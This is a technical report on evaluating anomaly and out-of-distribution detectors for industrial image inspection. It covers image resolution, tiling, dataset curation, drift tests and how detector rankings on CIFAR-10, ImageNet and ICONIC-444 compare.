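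| Detector | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 88.3 | 91.6 | 94.1 |
| RD4AD | 87.2 | 90.7 | 82.5 |
| MMR | 81.7 | 91.2 | 88.9 |
| CSFlow | 81.6 | 87.9 | 89.6 |
| MSFlow | 81.2 | 87.9 | 86.0 |
| DRAEM | 80.5 | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| GLASS | 77.4 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| SimpleNet | 76.8 | 80.7 | 81.1 |

Increasing the image size from 128 to 256 pixels improved the score of every detector except DRAEM, and the mean of the eight scores rose from 81.8% to 86.7%. A further increase to 512 pixels improved five detectors' scores and lowered three, leaving the mean about the same. Between 128 and 512 pixels, RD4AD fell from second to sixth, while GLASS rose from seventh to third. An engineer who chose between these two using 128-pixel images would have chosen RD4AD, which scored lower than GLASS at 512 pixels.

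AUROC understates how much PatchCore gains from higher resolution. The same experiment measured the share of good parts a detector accepts when its threshold lets through 2% of the defective ones. For PatchCore, this share was 33.4% at 128 pixels, 40.9% at 256 and 60.0% at 512. Going from 256 to 512 pixels added only 2.5 points of AUROC, but inspectors would have had almost a third fewer good parts to check by hand.

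The losses probably occur because most of these detectors depend on a network pretrained on smaller images. Each of the network's features responds to an area of fixed size in pixels, called the receptive field. When the width and height of the image double, this area covers only a quarter as much of the part, which may be too little to recognise a large defect. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* attributes the losses to receptive fields and to differences in which layers the detectors use. RD4AD also became significantly worse when *Exploring Intrinsic Normal Prototypes within a Single Image for Universal Anomaly Detection* (2025) raised the image size from 256 to 384 pixels, so its result at 512 is probably not specific to one set-up.

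Two other studies also found that detectors do better at higher resolution. Figueira and colleagues report that their detector's average AUROC on seven industrial datasets was 89.6% at 224 pixels, 93.0% at 512 and 92.7% at 672, so going beyond 512 brought no further gain. Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2025), in *Towards High-Resolution Industrial Image Anomaly Detection*, tested seven detectors at 256 and 512 pixels on photographs of bottle caps, mints and USB adaptors, which they chose because these products had the smallest defects in a larger dataset. All seven detectors improved at the higher resolution, by between 3 and 16 points, but the gains would probably be smaller for an average product.

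None of these experiments went down to 32 pixels or tested post-hoc detectors attached to a classifier, and a short literature search found no others that did. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) trained classifiers that could be used for such a test, on 100 ImageNet classes at 32, 64, 128 and 224 pixels, but measured their accuracy on eight other datasets rather than how well a detector could recognise outliers. The effect of resolution on a post-hoc detector at 32 pixels therefore has to be inferred from the mechanisms above and from comparisons in which other things also changed.

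*DUO* (2026) reports an AUROC of 99.9% for its detector at 256 pixels, with human faces as valid images and animal faces and microscope images as outliers. The researchers concluded that their method also works beyond low-resolution benchmarks. But the content changed along with the image size, so comparing these results with those from smaller images may reveal little about the effect of size. Content mattered a great deal in the same test, where DiffPath scored 59.3% on the animal faces and 99.8% on the microscope images, although both sets were the same size in pixels.

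### Tiles and false alarms

Images of 2,048 or 4,096 pixels often need too much memory for a network to process them whole. One solution is tiling, in which a program cuts the image into smaller squares, scores each one and rejects the image if any tile looks suspicious. Small faults keep their full size, but the detector now has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a share $p$ of valid tiles, and errors on different tiles are independent, the share of valid images with at least one false alarm among $n$ tiles is

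$$
1-(1-p)^n
$$

A 2,048-by-2,048-pixel image gives 16 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, and a 4,096-by-4,096-pixel image gives 64. If errors on different tiles were independent, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per tile would reject 15% of the smaller valid images and 47% of the larger ones. To keep the rate at 1% per image, it could wrongly flag only about one valid tile in 1,600 for the smaller images and one in 6,400 for the larger ones. In practice, errors are not independent, because an unusual but harmless surface can set off many tiles of the same part at once. This lowers the share of rejected images.

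Zhang, Xu and Zhou found that tiling does cause false alarms, because fine metal texture that is invisible in a shrunken image can look like a defect at full size. Their own method, HiAD, also scores a shrunken copy of the whole image and blends features from several image sizes. The AUROCs below, in percent, are for the bottle caps, mints and USB adaptors:

| Detector | Whole image, 256 pixels | Whole image, 512 pixels | 2,048 pixels, tiles only | 2,048 pixels, HiAD |
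|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 84.6 | 91.4 | 97.3 | 98.4 |
| Dinomaly | 85.6 | 89.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
| PaDiM | 81.8 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 89.7 |

Tiling helped PatchCore and Dinomaly but made PaDiM perform worse than it did on whole 512-pixel images. The tiled versions differ in more than resolution, since they also train several detectors for different parts of the image instead of one. Even so, PaDiM's decline shows that the extra detail can hurt more than it helps. CIFAR-10 images fit into the network whole, so testing on them doesn't show which detectors can handle tiles.

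### Faults that survive shrinking

Small images are still useful for testing gross faults. A black frame is black at any size, and a lens cap or a hand over half the lens still covers half the picture at 32 pixels. Wrong exposure also remains visible, because halving the brightness of every pixel before averaging gives the same result as halving it afterwards. The order also makes no difference for swapped colour channels, a transmission error in which, for example, the red values arrive as blue, because a program that shrinks an image usually averages each channel separately.

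Such tests are easy to run, and detectors do not always pass them. Krumpl and colleagues generated 25 kinds of artificial image, including black and white frames, stripes, noise and valid pictures with shuffled colour channels. At the 99% setting, most of their 22 detectors accepted more than 30% of these images. The pictures with shuffled channels were among the harder ones to detect, since their features lay close to those of valid images. Shuffled channels would be even harder to detect in photographs of bare grey metal, because the three channels are nearly identical and swapping them changes almost nothing.

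An engineer can therefore use 32-by-32-pixel images to find out early whether a type of detector tends to accept black frames or swapped colours. The engineer still needs to check the result on the plant's own classifier and at the plant's image size, because the same detector can do well with one network and badly with another, as MSP did on random noise.

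## What curated test sets leave out

People who build test sets usually keep images that are easy to label and drop those that fit two classes, are too dark to make out or show only the edge of an object. This makes sense for testing a classifier, because nobody can score an answer without an agreed label, but an input validator has to deal with the dropped images too.

The 2022 survey *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* criticises MVTec AD, the most common dataset for finding defective products, because its lighting is too consistent and its objects are too neatly aligned. Hönel and Nordqvist (2025), in *From Lab to Factory*, add that most pictures in such datasets show one centred object against a uniform background, without reflections, shadows or blur. According to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, most recent datasets contain only four or five types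 of defect, while a real product can have more than twenty.

Benchmark datasets also have clean training labels, which a plant may not have. Human inspectors can miss up to 25% of certain defects, so some defective parts end up among the "good" training images. When *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* replaced 16% of the good training images with defective ones, PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 89.2% to 84.7%, and SimpleNet's from 80.4% to 68.8%.

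Curation not only evens out the classes, as in CIFAR-10, but also makes the images more independent of one another. On a production line, many images may show the same part. Suppose a dataset has $n$ images, with $m$ of each part, and the detector's errors on two images of the same part have correlation $\rho$. For estimating an error rate, the dataset is then worth only

$$
n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}
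$$

independent images. Hönel and Nordqvist used 3,992 pictures of steel coupling links, with roughly 120 pictures of each link from different angles. If they kept every picture, the dataset shows only about 33 links. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be worth about 66 independent images.

### Conditions on a production line

The table compares common events on a production line with a typical curated test.

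| Event on the line | Effect on the images | Curated test |
|---|---|---|
| The conveyor stops | hundreds of nearly identical frames | a different object in each image |
| Dirt settles on the lens | the same smudge in every image until someone cleans it | clean lens |
| Lamps age | images darken over months | constant light |
| Someone replaces the camera | colour, sharpness and noise change overnight | same cameras for training and testing |
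| The plant changes supplier | valid parts have a new colour or surface | one source of parts |
| A tool breaks | a rare fault appears on many parts in a row | a fixed share of each fault |

A slow change can make a detector reject many more valid images, even if no single image looks wrong. Suppose the scores of valid images follow a normal distribution, and an engineer sets the threshold to reject the 1% with the highest scores. If ageing lamps then raise every score by half a standard deviation, the detector rejects 3.4% of valid images, and if they raise every score by a full standard deviation, it rejects 9.2%.

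When faults come in bursts, average detection rates are misleading. Suppose a production line makes 100 faulty parts in a week, 90 of them within two minutes because of the same cracked tool. A detector that recognises 19 of 20 fault types will miss at least 90 of the faulty parts if the cracked tool causes the one type it doesn't recognise.

### The press-shop study

Jin and colleagues tested whether a batch of images can reveal some of these changes. They had 6,131 photographs from three types of camera in the press shop, 3,345 of normal parts and 2,786 of faulty ones. They used 80% as the reference set and drew the test batches from the remaining 20%.

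The study reduced each image to a smaller set of numbers in four ways. One used an untrained network. The other three used the plant's classifier, which had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of up to 98%, and took its two class probabilities, its final label or the 2,048 values of a late layer. The study calls the late-layer version a trained autoencoder, although it appears to be part of the classifier. Each of the four was combined with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which gave eight drift detectors.

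In the first experiment, the test images were unaltered, and none of the eight detectors raised an alarm. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 1.00, and Jin and colleagues rated the highest ones as best. But when nothing has changed, a well-calibrated test produces p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 0.77 is no better than 0.12. A useful measure would be the share of unaltered batches that trigger an alarm, but estimating it requires many batches. At one part per second, a production line fills 144 batches of 600 images a day. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would send a worker to check the camera unnecessarily about seven times a day.

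The second experiment simulated six camera faults: salt-and-pepper noise (isolated black and white pixels), Gaussian blur, motion blur, random noise, underexposure and overexposure. The eight detectors caught the fault in 47 of the 48 combinations. The exception was the detector that used MMD with the class probabilities, which missed overexposure (p = 0.40).

Jin and colleagues suggest that overexposure was missed because it changed the images less than the other faults did. The choice of features may also have contributed, because the probabilities for two classes always add up to 1 and so contain only one independent number. That number hardly changes if the classifier gives a brighter picture the same label with similar confidence. The overexposure may not have affected the labels, but the study doesn't report the classifier's accuracy on the altered images.

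Jin and colleagues applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the class probabilities to find the smallest useful batch. The table shows some of the p-values, with 0 meaning the value rounds to zero. A p-value below 0.05 raises an alarm.

| Simulated fault | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images | 600 images | 1,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0 |
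| Underexposure | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motion blur | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian blur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recommendation to use at least 600 images is not firmly supported. The test detected motion blur with 50 images but missed it with 100, and the p-value for overexposure dropped from 0.55 to 0.02 when the batch grew by only 100 images. These jumps suggest that each value comes from a single random batch, so another batch of 600 might miss the overexposure. The largest batch also seems too large, because 20% of 6,131 photographs is only about 1,226.

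The third experiment, in which the batch contained only defective parts, gave a p-value of 0 with all eight detectors. The same sensitivity would cause constant false alarms in ordinary production. Jin and colleagues chose the mix of 55% normal and 45% faulty parts for training and say that it doesn't reflect the press shop, where most parts are normal. If 99% of the parts in an ordinary batch are normal, the share of "normal" labels differs from the reference set by about 44 percentage points. For a batch of 600, a difference of about 6 points is enough for an alarm. A plant therefore needs a reference set with the class mix of its own normal production.

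In the fourth experiment, Jin and colleagues used photographs from two of the three cameras as the reference set and tested on photographs from the third. All eight p-values were again 0. The test can therefore detect a new type of camera, but it doesn't show whether the classifier still works on that camera's photographs. It would also keep raising alarms until someone collected new reference images.

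The study is still useful because the photographs and classifier came from a plant, and manufacturing experts advised on the faults. Jin and colleagues say they adjusted the simulation until its results were indistinguishable from real faults. But they didn't test any real camera faults, and some of the simulated ones may be severe. They set the salt-and-pepper noise to a probability of 50%, and if this means that half of all pixels were corrupted, the fault would be obvious at a glance.

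A batch test also can't keep a single bad image away from the classifier. In a batch of 600, one image can change the gap the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures by at most 0.17 percentage points. If the rest of the batch matched the reference set perfectly, about 36 images would have to change before the test raised an alarm.

### Full-spectrum tests

A test can also include altered images that the detector should accept. In full-spectrum testing, the valid images include pictures of known classes that look different from the training images, while the outliers stay the same.

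Zhang and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet with three additional sets of valid images. ImageNet-C contains photographs digitally corrupted in 15 ways at five levels of severity, and the team drew 10,000 images from it. ImageNet-R shows known classes in other styles, such as paintings or cartoons. ImageNet-V2 contains ordinary photographs that other researchers collected later for the same classes.

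Most detectors' AUROC on near-OOD images fell by more than 10%. MSP's fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. MOS, which trains the classifier with broader groups of classes, had the smallest drop on near-OOD images, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training on more varied images also helped. SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, reached 61.2% on near-OOD images with the standard classifier and 69.7% with one trained on randomly altered and mixed images.

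The average hides how badly detectors do on the altered images. If a share $w$ of the valid images is altered, the overall AUROC is

$$
A=(1-w)\,A_{\text{original}}+w\,A_{\text{altered}}
$$

If half of the valid images were altered, MSP's near-OOD result of 60.8% would mean an AUROC of about 46% on the altered ones. In more than half of comparisons between an altered image of a known class and an image of a foreign object, MSP would then rate the altered image as more anomalous.

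In practice, however, rejecting these images is sometimes right. The classifier mislabelled many of the altered images, and its accuracy fell from 76.2% on the original images to 54.4% on the full-spectrum set. The full-spectrum test still counts rejecting a mislabelled altered image as a mistake. The test is most useful to a plant that wants to keep running when its images change slightly and has confirmed that the classifier can still label them.

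*Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou, 2022) builds a similar test from CIFAR-10. Its test set, CIFAR-10-R, contains the 10,000 original test images, 50,000 versions with everyday changes such as rotation, cropping or different colours, and 950,000 corrupted versions, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. These add up to 1,010,000 images, but the paper gives the total as 1,001,000. One of the ten classes is valid at a time, and images from the other nine are the outliers.

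The full set was too large for some methods, so Khazaie and colleagues tested four leading ones on a small part of it. Airplanes were the valid class, and the only change was a rotation by 90 degrees. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

| Method | Original airplanes | Original and rotated airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| FITYMI | 99.23 | 94.64 |
| CSI | 89.82 | 52.12 |
| PANDA | 87.45 | 75.99 |
| DN2 | 83.06 | 66.28 |

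Assuming equal numbers of original and rotated airplanes, CSI's AUROC on the rotated ones alone was about 14%. This is unsurprising because CSI learns by treating altered copies of the training images as outliers. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the product. Almonds fall past the camera at every angle, so a detector must ignore rotation. But if a pressed part that should always lie the same way appears rotated, it may have slipped off its holder, and an alarm is correct.

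Khazaie and colleagues ran the larger test with a simple detector that measures an image's distance to the nearest training image, using features from four networks pretrained on ImageNet. With the smaller of two transformers, ViT-B/16, the average AUROC fell from 94.9% to 80.2% with everyday changes and to 84.6% with corruptions. Scaling the feature vectors to length 1, as in the KNN score, raised these two results to 93.0% and 95.0%. Scaling didn't make every network more robust, though. With ResNet50, it raised all the scores but widened the gap between original and corrupted images from 7.7 to 10.9 points.

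CIFAR-10-R makes it easy to find detectors that react to harmless changes. But all its changes are digital, and some of the severely corrupted images may no longer be recognisable at 32 by 32 pixels.

### Real changes of light and camera settings

Real photographs can show whether digital changes to images are a good substitute for real changes in lighting and camera settings. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them repeatedly. They switched the ceiling lamps on and off and varied the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

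Camera settings alone could greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. A ResNet-50 correctly labelled 86.3% of the original test pictures, 80.1% of the photographs taken with the best manual settings, and only 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure. Some photographs from the best settings were so bright that people struggled to recognise what they showed, while some from the worst settings were easier to recognise. A curator who removes bad images by eye may therefore keep images that the classifier mislabels and discard others that it would label correctly.

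Baek and colleagues also tested five detectors with another network, EfficientNet-B0. They counted a detector as right if it accepted photographs that the network classified correctly and rejected those it misclassified. MSP, ReAct and ODIN did better than ViM and ASH under most settings. ViM accepted many photographs taken with settings under which the network classified almost nothing correctly. However, ViM did best of the five on images of foreign classes. An engineer who chose it for that reason could have poor protection against a badly adjusted camera.

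Training on digital changes did not prepare the classifier for real ones. Strong digital alterations to the training images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. When half of the training images were photographs from the test room instead, accuracy on ImageNet-ES was 55.8%. These figures are for the classifier, not the detectors, but they give reason to doubt that success against simulated camera faults carries over to real ones.

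A glowing screen doesn't cast shadows or reflect light the way a metal part does. A follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, is closer to factory conditions in this respect. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), it contains photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, with 192,000 test images.

Tests on industrial objects confirm that real changes affect some detectors much more than others. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, real changes in lighting, background and camera angle in photographs of aircraft engine blades lowered PatchCore's AUROC only from 71.9% to 70.3%. MSFlow's fell from 62.2% to 50.7% and GLASS's from 72.7% to 55.6%, both close to chance.

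MVTec AD 2, a newer version of MVTec AD, contains images of eight products, including glass vials and walnuts, under several lighting conditions. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that MSFlow's score for locating defects was 51.1% lower on a test set with mixed lighting than on the standard one. *SuperADD* (2026) describes a 2026 competition on the dataset in which teams trained their detectors only on images of good products. To prevent tuning on the test images, the organisers kept the correct answers secret. The final ranking gave equal weight to a team's place on the standard set and its place on the mixed-lighting set.

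Separate results for each lighting condition are more useful than one combined score. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports them for two versions of one defect detector. Underexposure lowered the scores of both, while overexposure changed little. One of the other lighting changes lowered the AUROC by 6.7 points in one version and 2.5 in the other. Each product had only 4 to 12 good images per condition, so a single unusual one could account for up to a quarter of the comparisons used to calculate AUROC. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) describes another dataset, M²AD, which combines changes in lighting and viewpoint.

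### Defect detection on low-quality images

Hönel and Nordqvist worked with images that combined several of these difficulties. A robot moved and turned forged steel coupling links in front of a camera, and both the metal and the background reflected the flash. The damaged links came from the plant's regular manual inspection over a long period. The training set had 3,424 images without defects. The test set had 568 images, 165 of which showed a dent, scratch or other defect.

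They began with CS-Flow, which estimates how probable an image's features are among those of good parts. On MVTec AD, its developers had reported an average AUROC of 98.7%. The table shows the results on the coupling links:

| Images | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | CS-Flow | 87.1% |
| Background blacked out | CS-Flow | 80.2% |
| Similar front views only | CS-Flow | 90.9% |
| Background removed, link centred | CS-Flow | 86.7% |
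| Background removed, link centred | GLASS | 94.1% |

After a promising first result, Hönel and Nordqvist checked which parts of the images had caused the high scores and found that most were in the background, not on the defects. When they blacked out the background, CS-Flow often still gave the black areas high scores. They suspected that the many viewing angles were the cause, and that the detector had learned a kind of average outline that matched no single image. Restricting the images to similar front views raised the AUROC and moved the high scores closer to the real defects, but it also made the test easier.

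A separate test of rotation used pictures of cables from MVTec AD. After training on upright pictures only, CS-Flow classified every rotated picture of a good cable as defective, and its AUROC was 63%. Training on rotated pictures as well raised the AUROC to about 94%. Plant operators can therefore fix this problem with more varied training images if they know which variation to expect.

GLASS, which trains on artificial defects, did best on the coupling links and gave no high scores to the background. Hönel and Nordqvist credit its ability to learn features suited to the task. The 94.1% comes from the best version they found, so it may be slightly too high. GLASS also lost 17 points when real conditions changed around the engine blades, so its success with varied angles doesn't show that it can cope with new lighting.

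To estimate how a detector will perform in the factory, Hönel and Nordqvist propose a scheme that chooses the threshold on one set of images and measures the errors on another:

1. Pool all the good images, and split the defective ones at random into two equal groups.
2. Take two groups of good images from the pool, each as large as one group of defective images, and train the detector on the remaining good images.
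3. Combine one group of good images with one group of defective images, and choose the threshold on them.
4. Apply this threshold to the other two groups and record the errors.
5. Repeat everything with new random splits, at least five to ten times, to see how much the results vary.

All images of the same part must be in the same set, or the detector will be tested on parts that also appear in its training data. With roughly 120 images per coupling link, randomly splitting the images would almost certainly put the same link in both sets.

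The scheme prevents the inflated results that come from choosing a threshold on the test images, and it shows how much the result depends on the split. But it uses equal numbers of good and defective images, so its accuracy figures don't apply to a production line where defects are rare. Random splits also mix older and newer images, so the detector is trained on images from the same weeks as the test images. An engineer who wants to know how ageing lamps or a new supplier affect the detector should train it on the oldest images, choose the threshold on later ones and measure the errors on the most recent.

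## Whether detector rankings carry over to industrial images

Even if CIFAR-10 scores are a poor guide to error rates on a production line, they can help an engineer choose a detector, provided that detectors rank in roughly the same order on both kinds of image. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Krumpl and colleagues, who compared 22 post-hoc detectors on ICONIC-444 in January 2026.

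### Tasks and outliers in ICONIC-444

The dataset has 3,132,406 images in 444 classes, of which 387 are kinds of food and 57 are other materials, such as glass, stones and coins. In each of its four tasks, the classifier learns some of the food classes and the detector has to reject everything else.

| Task | Known classes | Training images | Valid test images | Other food classes used as outliers |
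|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | 7 | 9,400 | 2,700 | 380 |
| Wheat | 12 | 83,200 | 23,700 | 375 |
| Kernels | 29 | 365,300 | 104,400 | 358 |
| Food-grade | 324 | 291,600 | 97,200 | 63 |

The outliers form four groups. The near-OOD group contains other food, and the far-OOD group contains 51 non-food classes. The "extreme" group contains photographs from ImageNet, Places365, Textures and iNaturalist (pictures of plants and animals). The "synthetic" group contains the 25 kinds of artificial image, such as black frames and stripes.

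"Near" covers very different things. On the Almond task it includes peanuts, but also pasta, coffee beans and sweets. On the Food-grade task it consists of nut shells and damaged or substandard food, including pasta that the researchers had drilled holes in. The Food-grade task is therefore more relevant to an engineer looking for slightly damaged goods, and the other three to one worried about items from a neighbouring product line.

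ICONIC-444 is closer to factory conditions than any dataset of web photographs. The machine that captured its images is almost identical to those in commercial use. KESTRELEYE, an Austrian company that employs two of the paper's three authors, provided the infrastructure, and experts in food sorting, agriculture and recycling advised on the classes.

The dataset is nevertheless heavily curated. The researchers ran one class at a time through the machine and cleaned it after every run. They then removed objects that were too small, too dark, out of focus or touching another object. To find the remaining bad images, they inspected those with extreme size, colour or brightness, and those whose features lay farthest from their neighbours. A later check of 63,936 images found only 25 with unexpected content.

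This cleaning makes the labels very reliable, but it removes images of almonds that touch or fall at the edge of the light. A commercial sorting machine also photographs such almonds, and its validator has to accept or reject them. Removing these images makes it easier to accept 99% of the valid ones. The cleaning may also have slightly favoured KNN, which scores images in much the same way as the search used to clean them. The search therefore probably removed some of the images that KNN would have been most likely to reject.

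A blue lamp behind the falling objects gives every picture the same background. To check whether the background reveals the class, Krumpl and colleagues covered the almonds with plain blue and trained a classifier on the rest of each image. It labelled 18.8% of the images correctly, compared with 14.3% for guessing among seven classes, so the background contains almost no information about the kind of almond. However, a detector can reject extreme outliers, such as landscape photographs, because they lack the blue background, without responding to the object at all.

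### The order of the detectors

The table shows 12 of the 22 detectors. All values are percentages, averaged over the four tasks, three training runs and two networks (ResNet18 and CCT, a small transformer). FPR95 and FPR99 here are the share of outliers accepted.

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD FPR99 | Far-OOD AUROC | FPR99 averaged over all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
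| GRAM | 88.13 | 35.74 | 54.59 | 94.03 | 23.47 |
| OpenMax | 86.50 | 44.06 | 80.23 | 90.45 | 71.37 |
| ViM | 85.53 | 45.37 | 66.79 | 93.57 | 44.69 |
| KNN | 84.32 | 43.75 | 65.54 | 92.47 | 49.37 |
| Mahalanobis | 82.33 | 48.23 | 68.30 | 87.75 | 48.67 |
| ReAct | 81.04 | 60.46 | 80.07 | 87.41 | 70.54 |
| MSP | 79.90 | 68.81 | 87.78 | 85.90 | 81.45 |
| SCALE | 79.46 | 60.90 | 80.74 | 86.74 | 71.44 |
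| ASH, common form | 78.92 | 62.47 | 83.09 | 85.70 | 76.73 |
| Energy | 77.59 | 59.77 | 78.72 | 84.65 | 71.02 |
| ATS | 76.35 | 66.27 | 80.76 | 86.04 | 42.76 |
| ASH-b | 64.45 | 86.50 | 95.60 | 66.32 | 90.87 |

GRAM leads in every column, although it was one of the weakest detectors on CIFAR-10. Despite its leading average, it does badly on some foreign objects. On the Almond task with ResNet18, when set to accept 95% of almonds, GRAM also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets, 57.6% of cigarette butts and 31.6% of one class of glass shards. A food plant that mainly needs to detect wood from splintering pallets would therefore gain little from using GRAM.

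The order also depends on the measure and on which image groups are averaged. OpenMax is second on near-OOD images by AUROC but only 13th of 22 by FPR99. ATS, which Krumpl and colleagues developed themselves, divides each image's logits by a temperature calculated from the intermediate layers. It ranks second by FPR99 averaged over all four groups, the order used in their main table, but 18th by near-OOD AUROC. Its average is good because it accepted only 2% of the extreme images and 20% of the synthetic ones, and these two groups make up half of the average. A plant whose cameras are reliable and never see unrelated scenes, such as landscapes, would care more about the other two groups.

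Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one detector is better than another. GRAM and ViM differ by only 2.6 points in average near-OOD AUROC, while the standard deviation across tasks, networks and training runs is 8.8 points for GRAM and 11.9 for ViM.

Methods that clip or rescale activations did much worse on ICONIC-444, relative to other detectors, than on ImageNet. In the ImageNet tests of Zhang and colleagues, ASH and ReAct were the two best post-hoc detectors for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. On far-OOD images, ASH beat MSP by 10.5 points and ReAct beat it by 8.4. On ICONIC-444, ReAct beat MSP by only 1.5 points, and the common form of ASH did slightly worse than MSP.

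On near-OOD images, however, ReAct beats MSP by a little over one point on both ImageNet and ICONIC-444. It ranks lower on ICONIC-444 because the feature-based detectors overtake it. ViM and KNN score four to five points below MSP on ImageNet but four to six points above it on ICONIC-444.

### A rank correlation over 17 detectors

The two benchmarks share 17 post-hoc detectors, not counting ASH. ASH is excluded because Krumpl and colleagues tested two forms of it, whose AUROCs differ by more than 14 points, while Zhang and colleagues list only one. Neither team published a rank correlation between the benchmarks, so the ranks and correlations below are calculated from their average AUROCs on near-OOD images.

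Some of the detectors are new to this report. Relative Mahalanobis takes an image's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the whole training set. Temperature scaling makes the probabilities less extreme before taking the highest one. KL matching compares an image's probabilities with the typical pattern for each class. DICE ignores the weaker connections in the output layer. GradNorm measures how strongly the image would change the network in a training step, and RankFeat removes the dominant component of the features.

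| Detector | Rank on ICONIC-444 | Rank on CIFAR-10 | Rank on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 1 | 16 | 15 |
| OpenMax | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| ViM | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| KNN | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| ODIN | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| ReAct | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| MSP | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Maximum logit | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| DICE | 12 | 15 | 11 |
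| Energy | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| KL matching | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| SHE | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| GradNorm | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| RankFeat | 17 | 13 | 17 |

Spearman's correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of detector $i$ and $n$ is the number of detectors, then

$$
\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}
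$$

The squared differences in rank between ICONIC-444 and CIFAR-10 add up to 442, so $\rho = 1 - 2652/4896 = 0.46$. GRAM contributes 225 of the 442, and without it the correlation rises to 0.71. Between ICONIC-444 and ImageNet, the correlation is −0.06, or 0.06 without GRAM.

Detector rankings on CIFAR-10, which is small and old, predict the rankings on industrial images better than those on the larger, more modern ImageNet do. The CIFAR-10 rankings also correlate more strongly with those on ICONIC-444 than with those on ImageNet, where the correlation is 0.32. An engineer might have expected ImageNet to be the better predictor, since its pictures are larger and more varied.

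The evidence is thin, however. With 17 detectors, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation beyond ±0.49 about one time in 20, so the correlation of 0.46 could be due to chance. The 0.71 is less convincing than it looks because it leaves out GRAM, the detector that fits worst. It also depends partly on GradNorm and RankFeat, which do badly almost everywhere. Leaving them out as well lowers the correlation to 0.60. Several of the 17 detectors, such as energy and maximum logit, are also nearly the same method, so they are not independent evidence.

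When choosing a detector, the loss in performance matters more than the correlation. Choosing by CIFAR-10 results would have led to a decent detector, but not the best one. KNN, the best of the 17 on CIFAR-10, has a near-OOD AUROC of 84.3% on ICONIC-444, 3.8 points less than GRAM and 4.4 more than MSP. ReAct, the best of the 17 on ImageNet, has 81.0%, only 1.1 points more than MSP. At the 99% setting, KNN accepts 66% of the near-OOD images and ReAct 80%, compared with 55% for GRAM.

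### Differences between the benchmarks other than the images

The benchmarks differ in their networks as well as their images. The ICONIC-444 results average two networks, one of them a transformer, while the CIFAR-10 results come from ResNet18 and the ImageNet results from ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues also trained and tested a ResNet18 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The near-OOD ranking on that subset has a correlation of about −0.01 with the ICONIC-444 ranking, so the larger network is not the reason ImageNet rankings carry over so poorly.

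GRAM's jump from 16th to first place is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from the software. Krumpl and colleagues used a version of the program that other researchers had modified, and they didn't run it on CIFAR-10. Doing so would show whether the modifications contributed to the jump, and it would require no industrial images.

The near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 show other everyday objects, photographed by many people with many cameras, whereas those for ICONIC-444 show other food, photographed with the same camera and lamps. A detector that exploits differences in how the images were taken would have an advantage on CIFAR-10 but not on ICONIC-444.

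### Compact classes or few classes

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the success of feature-based detectors to controlled image capture. Because the background and lighting stay the same, the images of each class should form a compact cluster, and a foreign object should fall outside all of the clusters. As evidence, they report that ICONIC-444 has a higher ratio of separation to spread than ImageNet (3.67 compared with 1.31) and less variation in pixel values (0.154 compared with 0.226).

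The comparison of the two ratios has another problem besides the different networks. The value of 3.67 comes from the Food-grade task, where Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM lose their lead to methods such as ReAct, DICE and ASH. If these three detectors depended on compact classes, they should have done well on the task where the researchers measured the compactness.

The number of classes is a more plausible explanation. The Food-grade task has 324 classes, while the other three have between 7 and 29. The ICONIC-444 averages weight all four tasks equally, so three quarters of each score comes from tasks with few classes. CIFAR-10 also has few classes, which could explain why its ranking is closer to ICONIC-444's than ImageNet's is.

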